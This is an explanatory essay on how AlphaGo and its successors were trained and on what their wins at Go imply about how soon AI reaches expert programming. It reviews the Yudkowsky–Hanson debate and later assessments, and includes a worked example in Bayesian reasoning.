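# What success at games such as Go shows about how soon AI reaches expert programming and other skilled work

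## The question, and how the Go programs worked

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 international titles, and won four. Go is an ancient board game for two players, and computer scientists had long regarded it as the hardest of the classic games for a machine. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, put the match's audience at over 200 million in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), which he wrote for the tenth anniversary.

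Five months before the Seoul match, AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the DeepMind paper that described that earlier match, noted that the field had expected such a result to be at least a decade away. It closed with the hope that machines could now reach human level in other "seemingly intractable" domains. Writing software was an obvious candidate, since it is skilled and well paid and in 2016 people still did nearly all of it. But it was unclear whether beating professionals at Go is evidence about how soon machines will program as well as experts, or do other skilled work. Informed people have disagreed about this. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, for example, drew opposite lessons from AlphaGo's successor.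 The question is hard to settle partly because "Go matters for programming" can mean at least four things.

It can mean *skill transfer*, in which a trained system does better at a second task because of what it learned on the first. For example, a model that had practised Go would show skill transfer if it then fixed more bugs in computer code than an otherwise identical model that had not. AlphaGo could not have been used to test this, because its networks took in a 19-by-19 board and gave out move probabilities or an estimate of the result, so they could not take code as input.

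It can mean *method reuse*, where engineers take the training procedure that worked on one task and apply it to another. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind used a generalised form of their Go procedure to train a chess program from scratch, with no prior training on Go. The program beat Stockfish, a world-champion chess engine.

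It can mean *evidence about difficulty*, which is a success that changes how hard we think other tasks are, whether or not any skill or method carries over. Suppose that in 2015 someone thought AI was decades away from both professional-level Go and expert programming, because both seemed to need intuition. Once a program plays Go at a professional level, that person has reason to expect expert programming sooner, even if the eventual programming system has nothing in common with AlphaGo.

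It can also mean that the win brought *money and people* to the field. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who spent a sabbatical rebuilding a Go program, says in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang* that the Go breakthroughs of 2014 to 2016 were among the things that got him into AI. His account illustrates how such wins can attract people, but one person's recollection can't show how large the effect was.

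Any of these can be true while the others are false. Reusing the Go method produced a stronger chess player, but no skill at Go transferred to chess. Newcomers inspired by the match could get AI to expert programming with tools unrelated to Go, and the win would then have hastened expert programming without being evidence that programming was easy. A method might also carry over to a new task but leave the date unclear, if the task needs something else that nobody has yet. To judge the claims about method, it helps to know how the Go programs worked.

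### How AlphaGo chose a move

Players of Go take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. This makes Go a clear example of a *bounded task*, one with fixed rules, a known set of moves and an automatic score. A computer could in principle play perfectly by working through every continuation, but there are far too many. Silver and colleagues put the typical choice at about 250 legal moves and the typical game at about 150 turns, against 35 and 80 for chess. Raising the number of moves to the power of the number of turns gives a count of possible games about 360 digits long for Go and 124 for chess. The score also comes only at the end of the game, so a program gets no direct signal that, for example, move 40 was the mistake.

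A program can shorten such a search in two ways. It can consider fewer moves at each turn, if it can judge which ones are promising, and it can stop before the end of the game, if it can estimate who is ahead. AlphaGo had a neural network for each of these judgments.

The *policy network* takes a position and assigns a probability to every legal move. DeepMind's team first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. After about three weeks of training, the move it rated most probable matched the human's in 57% of positions that it had not trained on. The best earlier figure from other groups was 44.4%. At this stage the network had only learned to imitate human players, and its training had not rewarded winning.

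The team then switched to *reinforcement learning* (RL), which is training by trial and reward rather than by copying examples. They used *self-play*, in which a system plays against copies of itself. The current policy network played earlier versions drawn at random from a pool, and the only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each batch of games, the procedure made every move of the winner a little more probable and every move of the loser a little less. This is a crude way to assign credit, since a won game contains bad moves too, but it works on average over many games. After one day of training, on 10,000 batches of 128 games each, the network beat the imitation-trained network more than 80% of the time. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations before each move.

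The *value network* takes a position and outputs one number, its estimate of who will win. Training it on human games worked poorly, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result. The network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. So the team generated more than 30 million games of self-play and kept a single position from each. After a week of training on those, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234, close enough to show that what the network had learned also applied to new games.

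*Tree search* ties the networks together. The phrase means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one, and AlphaGo's variety, Monte Carlo tree search, grows its tree of continuations a little at a time, mostly where the prospects look good. Each pass starts from the position on the board and follows, at every turn, the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

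Q(a) is the average result of the earlier passes that went through this move, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives it, N(a) is the number of passes that have already tried it, "total visits" counts the passes through all the moves available at that turn, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly but that have rarely been tried. For example, if 100 passes have reached a position, a move with a probability of 40% has a bonus of 4c while it is untried. After nine visits the bonus falls to 0.4c, and Q has much more influence on the choice.

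When a pass goes past the edge of the tree, AlphaGo adds the new position and evaluates it both with the value network and by playing the game out to the end with a much cruder move-picker. This move-picker agrees with human experts only 24% of the time but takes two microseconds per move instead of three milliseconds. AlphaGo averages the two evaluations and carries the result back along the path, updating Q and N at every step. When its time is up, it plays the most visited move.

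Silver and colleagues tested these parts separately. Using only the value network, without playouts, AlphaGo was already better than every other Go program. With both forms of evaluation, it won at least 95% of its games against the versions that had only one. The network trained to imitate human players guided the search better than the stronger network from self-play. They suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL narrows the network onto a single best one. Self-play improved the final program mainly through the value network.

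That paper describes the version that beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games in October 2015. Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games they played over the same days. The program that played Lee Sedol five months later used the same design with larger networks, and its value network was trained, over several rounds, on games played by the full program, including its search.

The best-known move of the Seoul match, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, fits this design. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers put the chance that a human would have chosen it at 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated humans would almost never make such a move, but a search can select it if the passes that try it keep producing good results. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, describes AlphaGo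 as built from "fairly standard pieces", and most of them did predate it. Monte Carlo tree search had already brought Go programs to strong amateur level, and the type of network came from image recognition.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) described the next program, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned without human games. Its network received only the current and recent positions of the stones, whereas the earlier networks had also received hand-made descriptions of the board, such as how many stones a move would capture. This single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of the winner. The search no longer used crude playouts and relied on this network alone.

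A change in the role of search made this possible. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used search only to choose moves during play, after its networks had been trained. In the version that played Lee Sedol, the value network learned from the results of games played by the whole program, including its search. AlphaGo Zero also used search to produce the training data for its move probabilities, in the following cycle.

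1. The program plays a game against itself. Before every move it runs 1,600 passes of tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and records what share of the visits each move received. It picks its move according to those shares.
2. The game ends and the rules give a winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess, made without search, comes closer to the visit shares, and so that its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual winner.
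4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

As an invented example of the third step, suppose the network gives move A 50% and move B 10%. The search tries A first, finds that it goes badly once the opponent replies, and shifts its effort, so that B ends with 1,100 of the 1,600 visits, or 69%. Training then pushes the network's probability for B in positions like this one from 10% towards 69%. The next time such a position comes up, the search starts from where the last one finished and can use its 1,600 passes to look further ahead. Choosing moves by visit share usually gives much stronger play than the network's raw guess, so the network nearly always has a better target to train towards, and that target improves as the network does.

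In symbols, the network turns a position into move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, the search gives visit shares **π**, the game gives a result *z* of +1 or −1, and training reduces

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

AlphaGo Zero's training had only one goal, which was to minimise the sum of these three terms. The first penalises wrong estimates of the winner, and the second penalises guesses that differ from the search. The third keeps the parameters θ small so that the network does not just memorise.

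In the first run the program played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. At 72 hours it played that version under the time limits of the Seoul match and won 100 games to 0, using 4 specialised chips while the older version used 48. A second run with a larger network took about 40 days and 29 million games. The finished player reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. The same network reached 3,055 when it played its first guess with no search. Even after 29 million games of practice, much of the program's strength still came from looking ahead during play.

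The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of learning without human games, because the winning program also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues compared network designs on identical data and found that a newer type of network was worth over 600 Elo points and that merging the two networks into one was worth around 600 more. A program that learned from human games could have made both gains. In a cleaner test, they trained the new network on human games alone. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

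AlphaGo Zero was given some human knowledge, although its paper is titled "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge". It had the exact rules, which its search used to work out the position after each imagined move and to score finished games. It also had the list of legal moves, a network structured to fit the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one. The paper describes the approach as most directly applicable to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see the whole board.

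Two successors loosened some of these requirements. AlphaZero, the program that beat Stockfish, no longer relied on the board's symmetry, allowed for draws, and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with one algorithm and almost identical settings. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which replaced the game's rules inside the search with its own learned model of what follows from a move. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

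The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to be both general and strong. "General" describes the algorithm, since DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, starting each from random parameters. It also trained MuZero separately on each game. The AlphaZero that overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 chips generating its practice games, would have had to start again from scratch to play shogi. The programs from AlphaGo to MuZero are thus strong evidence that methods can be reused for different games, but none of them transferred skill from one game to another.

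### Language models, and three bars for expert programming

The systems that now write software are language models, which are a different kind of system. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, it picks a token, appends it, and repeats. Its training begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict large amounts of existing text and code. This resembles the first stage of AlphaGo's training, in which it learned to predict strong players' next moves, except that the material covers nearly everything people write down. Developers then often add RL with a *verifiable reward*, which is computed by an automatic check such as a test suite or a known answer. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the check grades each one as right or wrong, and training makes the successful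 attempts more probable.

In its simple form this is closer to the one day of self-play in the 2016 AlphaGo than to the cycle in AlphaGo Zero, so whether language models "use the same RL as AlphaGo" depends on which version is meant. Each attempt gets one score, which is applied to every token in it. In his introduction to the Jang interview, Dwarkesh says that plain RL has to work out which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer, whereas AlphaGo's search offers a better choice at every move. In fact, the search's choice is usually better, but not always.

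The other half of the question also needs a definition, because people use "programs as well as an expert" in at least three senses, each with different requirements.

The narrowest form of expert programming is *contest programming*, which consists of short, fully specified puzzles that hidden tests score automatically. A typical puzzle gives a list of 200,000 numbers and asks for the longest unbroken run whose sum is divisible by seven. The program must answer within two seconds of computing time. Trying every run is far too slow, so the contestant has to find a faster method. Because human contestants solve the same puzzles under the same time limits, "expert" can be defined simply as a place in the rankings.

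A second bar is repository tasks with tests. A repository is the store of files that make up a software project, often hundreds of files written by many people. The system receives a repository and a written bug report or feature request, and has to find the right place in the code and change it without breaking anything else. The task is stated less clearly than a programming puzzle. Tests again determine the score, but they may pass a bad fix or reject a good one.

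The widest bar is *professional software work*, the building and maintaining of large programs whose requirements are partly unstated. Customers and colleagues, rather than a test suite, determine whether someone is good at it, sometimes years later. Even a Go program has unstated requirements. Whoever orders one will ask for the normal rules, under which two human players finish by agreeing which stones are dead. A computer training against itself has no such agreement, and nothing in the request warns the programmer about this. The programmer has to notice the gap and pick a convention that a machine can apply. Under the usual choice, Tromp–Taylor scoring, a group that any human would call lost can still be awarded territory unless the opponent plays on and captures it. Jang told Dwarkesh that he had recently had a bug in his own code involving such a position.

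The same software can look very different depending on which of these standards is applied. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* describes how, ten years after the match, Lee returned to the hotel where he had lost and talked with the head of Enhans, a Korean start-up, about making Go easier for beginners. Using the conversation as instructions, the company's AI agents searched the web, wrote the code and produced a playable Go application in about 20 minutes. Lee tried it and thought it seemed stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. The agents had to work from loose, spoken instructions like a client's, which programmers don't have to do in contest puzzles. But the company was demonstrating its own product, and the application's playing strength came from an existing open-source Go engine that the agents had built into it. Lee's short game on stage tested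 that engine far more than the code the agents had written around it.

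## Arguments over what one win at Go shows

In late January 2016, when DeepMind published AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that human-level AI might be close. He said people occasionally asked him for such signs, and warned that non-specialists take alarm too easily. He did not count robotic cars or the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov as signs.

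His reasoning did not depend on AlphaGo's design, and he added that deep learning might not be the method that eventually gets AI to human level. Go is very hard for the search techniques that work in chess, and human masters play it largely by intuition. He argued that they can do this because the learning algorithm of the human cortex (the outer layer of the brain) works well on many kinds of material. Deep learning now seemed to do something similar at Go, and a single network design had already learned to play many old Atari games. If artificial learning methods were starting to generalise as the cortex does, he concluded, human intelligence is probably less complicated than it looks.

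This claim about difficulty also suggests why Deep Blue did not count. Its engineers built in much of its chess expertise by hand, so its success was weak evidence about how much a machine can learn for itself.

The weak step in the argument is inferring that a network learns the way the cortex does because it plays Go as well as an intuitive human. A network can match human intuition on one task with a method that works on few others. The Atari results help somewhat, since one design worked on many different games, but all of them were video games with scores.

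### Throwing away human Go knowledge

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in October 2017, after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games. By then he was arguing against Hanson in particular. The two had debated on a blog in late 2008 and on stage in June 2011, and the e-book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects the exchange. "Foom" was their word for a sudden local takeoff, in which one AI system improves itself over weeks or hours until it is far ahead of everything else. Yudkowsky thought this likely, while Hanson expected growth to spread across an economy of AI systems and firms that trade parts and knowledge.

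Yudkowsky and Hanson's dispute over "foom", a sudden and rapid rise in AI ability, rested on a disagreement about the main source of intelligence, which matters for programming whether or not such a rise ever happens. Yudkowsky gave most of the credit to *architecture*, the basic design of a mind and how it learns. Hanson gave it to *content*, the knowledge and special-purpose skills that accumulate over time. If Hanson is right, an expert programming system requires a long build-up of programming knowledge, much of it specific to particular trades, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, a good enough learner could pick up the whole skill quickly.

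Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to hold that accumulated human knowledge was the barrier that would keep AI from advancing rapidly in many areas at once. Yudkowsky put his own view as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, in standard openings, tactics and schools for children, and AlphaGo Zero played better without using any of it.

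He also argued that DeepMind's success counted against Hanson's view, which implied that no single laboratory would get far ahead because adapting AI to a new area would take components from many companies. DeepMind had done it alone with a fairly simple system. He added that progress had been extremely fast. In two years, computer Go had gone from having no program that came close to beating a professional to having programs so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest. Yudkowsky admitted that this was faster than he would have predicted.

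He also conceded that Go is a closed system that suits self-play, and that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI. But he argued that people have some extra ingredient that makes them general, and that AlphaGo lacks it. If progress were going to be slow and piecemeal even with that ingredient, he reasoned, it should look even slower and more piecemeal without it.

DeepMind's own comparison supports part of this, since the self-taught player soon overtook the same kind of network trained on human games. The contrast between three days and several centuries is shakier. One reader of the essay on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, guessed that some 120 million people had ever played Go seriously, at about 44,000 games each, or roughly five trillion games in all. That is a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero played. But by the same estimate, one person plays only 44,000 games in a lifetime,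 about a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. Another reader pointed out that the number of games is a poor measure of practice, since strong players also learn by solving set problems and reviewing games together.

A third reader raised a more important difficulty, which is that most of what anyone knows comes from other people. Someone who has never been to China can't learn about it from personal experience, and neither could a general AI. In Go, the board and the rules contain everything a player needs. AlphaGo Zero could do without human knowledge of the game because it could rediscover that knowledge by playing. A program can't discover a country's tax code that way, or the habits of the accountants who will use the software.

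Peter McCluskey, also commenting on the essay, questioned Yudkowsky's favourite example of the importance of architecture, the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that three-year-old children score slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests and do better only at learning from others. If that is right, much of the human advantage comes from absorbing accumulated content, as Hanson had argued.

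### Hanson's reply: one more tool

Hanson answered within days. He granted that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He wrote that AI progress averaged over all those tasks had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might be centuries away.

Hanson added that computing has long had simple, general tools that are superhuman at specific jobs. A sorting routine can sort a list faster than any person, and linear regression makes better predictions from a table of figures than people do by eye. These tools have not brought human-level AI close. Most useful software combines many simple tools in very complex ways, and managing that complexity is the main problem for its builders. In payroll software, for example, sorting the employees by name takes one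 line of code, while the rules for overtime, sick leave and pensions take thousands. Hanson welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another simple tool, but he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed for human-level AI, or near the last.

He said he had never claimed that all such tools had been found, so finding another did not count against his view. Better evidence would come from looking at the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. The human brain is arguably one such system, and AI might someday provide others.

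Readers of the reply mostly accepted that AlphaGo Zero didn't prove either position, but they disagreed over whether it was weak evidence or none. One called it weak evidence for Yudkowsky and complained that Hanson was treating it as essentially zero. This reader argued that earlier game programs had used many hand-made details to capture the structure of their game, and that AlphaGo Zero did better by removing them, the opposite of what one would expect if such complexity were necessary. Hanson answered that he was giving the result the weight it deserved, as the difference between having N simple tools and having N+1.

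He compared this to terrorism. A large attack is technically evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each day without one is slight evidence of the opposite, and even at a constant rate a large attack will happen now and then. The evidence from the attack and from the quiet days before it may cancel out. He thought the arrival of one impressive tool and the long stretches without one might likewise leave opinion unchanged.

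### How far the win should move a forecast

A worked example makes it easier to see where the two men part. All of the numbers are invented. Let S be the hypothesis that simple learning methods suffice for most skilled work, and suppose that before the win someone gives S a probability of 20%. Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards. In its simplest form it is

odds on S after the win = odds on S before × P(win | S) / P(win | not S)

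The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times as likely the win was if S is true than if S is false. Suppose the probability of S before the win was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). If the win was three times as likely under S, the odds become 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 0.3 and the probability 23%.

Suppose also that AI has a 60% chance of programming as well as an expert by some given date if S is true, and a 10% chance if S is false. Before the win, the overall chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. The last column shows the same calculation using the probabilities of S after the win.

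| Likelihood ratio | Probability of S | Probability of expert programming by the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 20% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 23% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 43% | 31% |

Two people who agree on everything except the likelihood ratio can therefore make quite different forecasts after watching the same match. The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson was close to this, though neither gave a figure for the ratio. Yudkowsky thought that a simple learner would be unlikely to master Go so quickly in a world where skill requires complicated machinery or centuries of accumulated content, which implies a ratio well above 1. Hanson thought that simple tools with one superhuman ability turn up in both kinds of world, which implies a ratio close to 1.

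The same arithmetic shows when Hanson's point about quiet days holds. Suppose a tool as striking as AlphaGo Zero appears in 30% of years if S is true and in 10% of years if it is false. A year with such a tool multiplies the odds on S by 3, and a year without one multiplies them by 70/90, or about 0.78. After one such tool, four quiet years bring the odds almost back to where they began, and a fifth takes them lower. So a single win can leave the odds on S no higher than before, provided that nothing comparable happens for several years on either side of it.

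Some of Hanson's readers denied that those years had been quiet. Neural networks had recently transformed image recognition and learned Atari games, and one reader counted AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth result of its kind. If three such results were independent and had a ratio of 3 each, they would raise S from 20% to 87%. The actual results should raise it less, because they all came from training large neural networks on fast chips. Someone who had already learned from image recognition that this works unexpectedly well had less reason to be surprised by a success at Go, and should have changed their estimate of S less.

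The step from S to programming is also open to dispute. S matters less to the forecast if simple methods suffice for most skilled work but not for programming. If the chances are 30% when S is true and 17.5% when it is false, instead of 60% and 10%, the forecast still starts at 20%, but a likelihood ratio of 3 raises it only to 23%.

### What else could explain the win

A likelihood ratio also depends on how easily the win could have happened for other reasons. Just before the Seoul match in March 2016, Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy and forecasting, argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that observers should adjust for hardware, data and effort before they read much into AlphaGo's algorithms.

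The adjustment for hardware is large. The smallest version that DeepMind tested ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, and Brundage judged that it would be only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, more than any previous Go program he knew of. With the same algorithms, the extra hardware raised AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, roughly the gap between an amateur and a professional. The project also had a large collection of human games and a team of 15 to 20 people, some of them experts in computer Go. A project with these resources had a fair chance of beating a professional even if simple methods are not enough for most skilled work, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

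Brundage had written that success through self-play alone would be more impressive and should raise estimates of how general the methods are. A year and a half later, DeepMind achieved this with AlphaGo Zero, which also played on far less hardware than the 2016 version. This partly addressed his argument, but the result still had to be adjusted for effort because the same specialised laboratory had done the work.

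Some years later, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection in a discussion whose transcript he published with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been, and asked whether neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess engines' strength over time. Chess is a useful comparison because programmers had worked on it steadily for decades. A smooth line for chess would suggest that some of the leap in Go came from a sudden increase in effort on a game that programmers had worked on less.

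Brundage also distinguished between general methods and general systems, a distinction that affects what the win shows about programming in particular. He accepted that deep reinforcement learning was a fairly general method, because it had by then worked in Atari games, robotics and dialogue with little adjustment. But each application produced a separate system that could do only one thing. Building a single system with many abilities requires skill transfer, where there had not yet been a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo. He wrote that progress towards general methods does not entail much progress towards general systems.

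How much this weakens the argument from Go depends on the programming task. A narrow system could be enough for contest programming, where the puzzles are fully specified. Professional software work draws on ordinary language, knowledge of the customer's business and a sense of what people will find confusing, so a general method for building narrow systems is much less useful for it.

### A harder game

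DeepMind's next big target was StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, put up buildings and fight with armies in real time, without seeing the whole map. DeepMind wrote in *AlphaStar* (2019), its announcement of its StarCraft program, that researchers had sought increasingly complex games because these capture different elements of the intelligence needed for scientific and real-world problems. If so, a win at StarCraft should be better evidence about other skilled work than a win at Go.

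AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, in the summer of 2019. That November, in a post titled *AlphaStar*, the LessWrong user orthonormal called it an impressive advance for reinforcement learning, because the method had worked at all in a game with so many possible situations, but denied that it was progress towards general AI. The program could directly do nothing but select points and press keys, so it had to learn useful concepts such as attacking a certain unit or staying out of its range.

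According to orthonormal, AlphaStar lacked causal reasoning of the form "if I did X, they could do Y, so I had better do something else". AlphaStar's training used a population of players that competed with one another. When some of them discovered Y, players that relied on X lost and were replaced. The survivors behaved as if they had thought about Y, but only because Y had come up in training. When human opponents tried something that had not come up, AlphaStar often responded poorly. In one game it walled in its own new units with factories. The rules allowed it to lift the buildings out of the way, but it destroyed one and began rebuilding it in the same place before the units could leave.

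Other readers disagreed with the diagnosis. One pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's network plays at a professional level without search, even in positions that never arose in training, and asked how this differs from reasoning. This reader saw causal reasoning as one more kind of computation, which a large enough network could learn. Another thought that coping with a vast number of situations is itself progress towards general AI, because the real world has even more of them. The factory blunder turned out to come from a version of AlphaStar that was only partway through its training.

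Within days a newer version beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, by four games to one. In response, orthonormal withdrew the post's suggestion that DeepMind was giving up short of the very best players, but stood by the rest, arguing that the new version still placed buildings badly and had no plan for the late game. A year later orthonormal extended the criticism to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which also seemed to lack anything like a causal model.

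Later events in programming weaken this argument as a reason to expect slow progress there. Finding a bug involves working out what a program would have done if one line had been different, which is close to the reasoning that orthonormal described. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new coding agents, he said that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". His reaction suggests that whatever the agents lacked was less of an obstacle to writing software than he had thought, though one person's reaction can't establish that they reason causally.

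### What language models did to both arguments

Hanson had said the best evidence would be the actual complexity of strong, broad systems. In 2017 brains were the only such systems. Others now exist, and their design is evidence against his view, although their content supports it.

Most large language models use the transformer, a network design made mainly of one kind of block repeated many times. GPT-3 is arguably simpler in structure than the original AlphaGo, but it could do a far wider range of things. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reread Yudkowsky's essay a few years after it appeared and thought Yudkowsky could have said much the same about GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had taken an off-the-shelf design, added a great deal of computing power and beaten many specialised systems. A year later it got substantially better results by making the model bigger.

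This fits poorly with what Hanson expected. In the original debate he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought highly of Cyc, a project whose staff have been entering facts about the world by hand as logical statements since the 1980s. He also predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc's database well before it could use ordinary human writing. The reverse happened, and developers of language models have not needed Cyc.

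But these systems did need the content that Hanson considered essential. Language models get their breadth from pretraining on human text and code, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky had praised for doing without human knowledge. The reader who brought up China had described language models' situation quite well. AlphaGo Zero's independence from human knowledge, the feature that most impressed people in 2017, was a poor guide to what would work next in programming. The first AlphaGo, which imitated human experts before it practised against itself, was a better guide.

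So Yudkowsky was right that a simple learner could achieve a lot, but he thought little of human content. Hanson was right to value that content, but he assumed that using it would take a great deal of special-purpose machinery. Neither had stressed the possibility that a simple learner could absorb the content just by predicting the next word of human text. Hypothesis S therefore needs to be qualified to say that simple learning methods have achieved much in skilled work where people have left a large written record of how they do it. Programmers have left an enormous one.

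### Keeping score

Yudkowsky thinks he won the debate. He has since said that reality turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own was, and that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs in order to generalise. He also concluded, contrary to his older view, that if more computing power alone can make systems very capable, AI might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any foom begins.

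Hanson has conceded less. AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, lists what could change his mind, including examples of large, lumpy innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero had come out two years earlier, so he apparently did not regard it as a sufficient example. He was still examining Yudkowsky's case in September 2025, when *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) reviewed a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. By then Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about what goals AI systems would have, and no longer about Go.

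*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) is the most thorough outside assessment. In it, the blogger 1a3orn searched the roughly 700 pages of the debate for claims that later events could test, and asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by what has happened since.

| Claim | Who held it | 1a3orn's call |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built knowledge bases such as Cyc are a promising route to AI | Hanson | Yudkowsky was right to reject it |
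| AI will arrive before computer emulations of whole brains | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AI systems will find it hard to share what they have learned | Yudkowsky | Hanson was right to reject it |
| Improvements in one AI project will rarely help another | Yudkowsky | Hanson was right to reject it |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Yudkowsky | Hanson was right to reject it |
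| Human knowledge matters little beside the right architecture | Yudkowsky | Too unclear to call |
| Simple architectures will generalise very widely | Yudkowsky, by his later account | No call, because the debate contains no clear statement of it |

1a3orn judged Hanson slightly ahead of Yudkowsky overall, mainly because of computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. In a discussion under the post, 1a3orn wrote that computing power per training run grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while algorithms became about 44 times as efficient. Brundage's hardware figures for AlphaGo had already suggested that computing power was important.

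AlphaGo Zero is most relevant to the claim about human knowledge. 1a3orn counted it as some evidence for Yudkowsky, but noted that AlphaStar needed human games to get started and that GPT-4 needed a large fraction of all human writing. 1a3orn thought Hanson would have the stronger case on this claim if language models matter more than AlphaGo Zero for the future of general AI, which still seemed uncertain in 2023. For programming, this is no longer uncertain, because the systems that write the code are language models.

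Commenters disputed several of these judgments. Some thought Yudkowsky had been right that AI systems would have trouble sharing what they learn, because developers mostly train each new language model from scratch. Others replied that merging two models' parameters works if the models share the early part of their training. One commenter sided fully with Hanson on human knowledge, arguing that the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people and that game-playing programs had been the exception. The same commenter thought Yudkowsky had been clearly more accurate about short timelines and general architectures, and Hanson about the importance of computing power and large, heavily funded projects.

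In another discussion, a LessWrong user objected to placing events on a spectrum between the two men's views, because deep learning had contradicted both men in different ways. This is the fairest of these verdicts, given how language models turned out. It also fits with 1a3orn's difficulty in finding anything to score, since the two men wrote hundreds of pages on how intelligence works but made very few clear predictions.

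## Forecasts of Go and of programming, and how they came out

How much a win at Go should change a forecast depends on how surprising it was. Silver and colleagues described people's expectations, remarking that the field had thought the result was at least a decade away. Yudkowsky instead compared the win with the trend in Go programs' improvement, claiming in his Facebook post that it came at least a decade ahead of that trend.

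### Whether the win came early

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had publicly expected a long wait. But Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go, and some people he had heard from were more hopeful. About a year before the win, he asked Michael Bowling how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said five years at most. At a meeting around the same time, game AI specialists generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

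The claim about the trend is weaker. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated computer Go's progress and predicted that programs would surpass the best humans in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee five years later, about a year after the predicted date. Yamashita's accuracy was partly luck. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thought Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had redone the calculation in early 2015.

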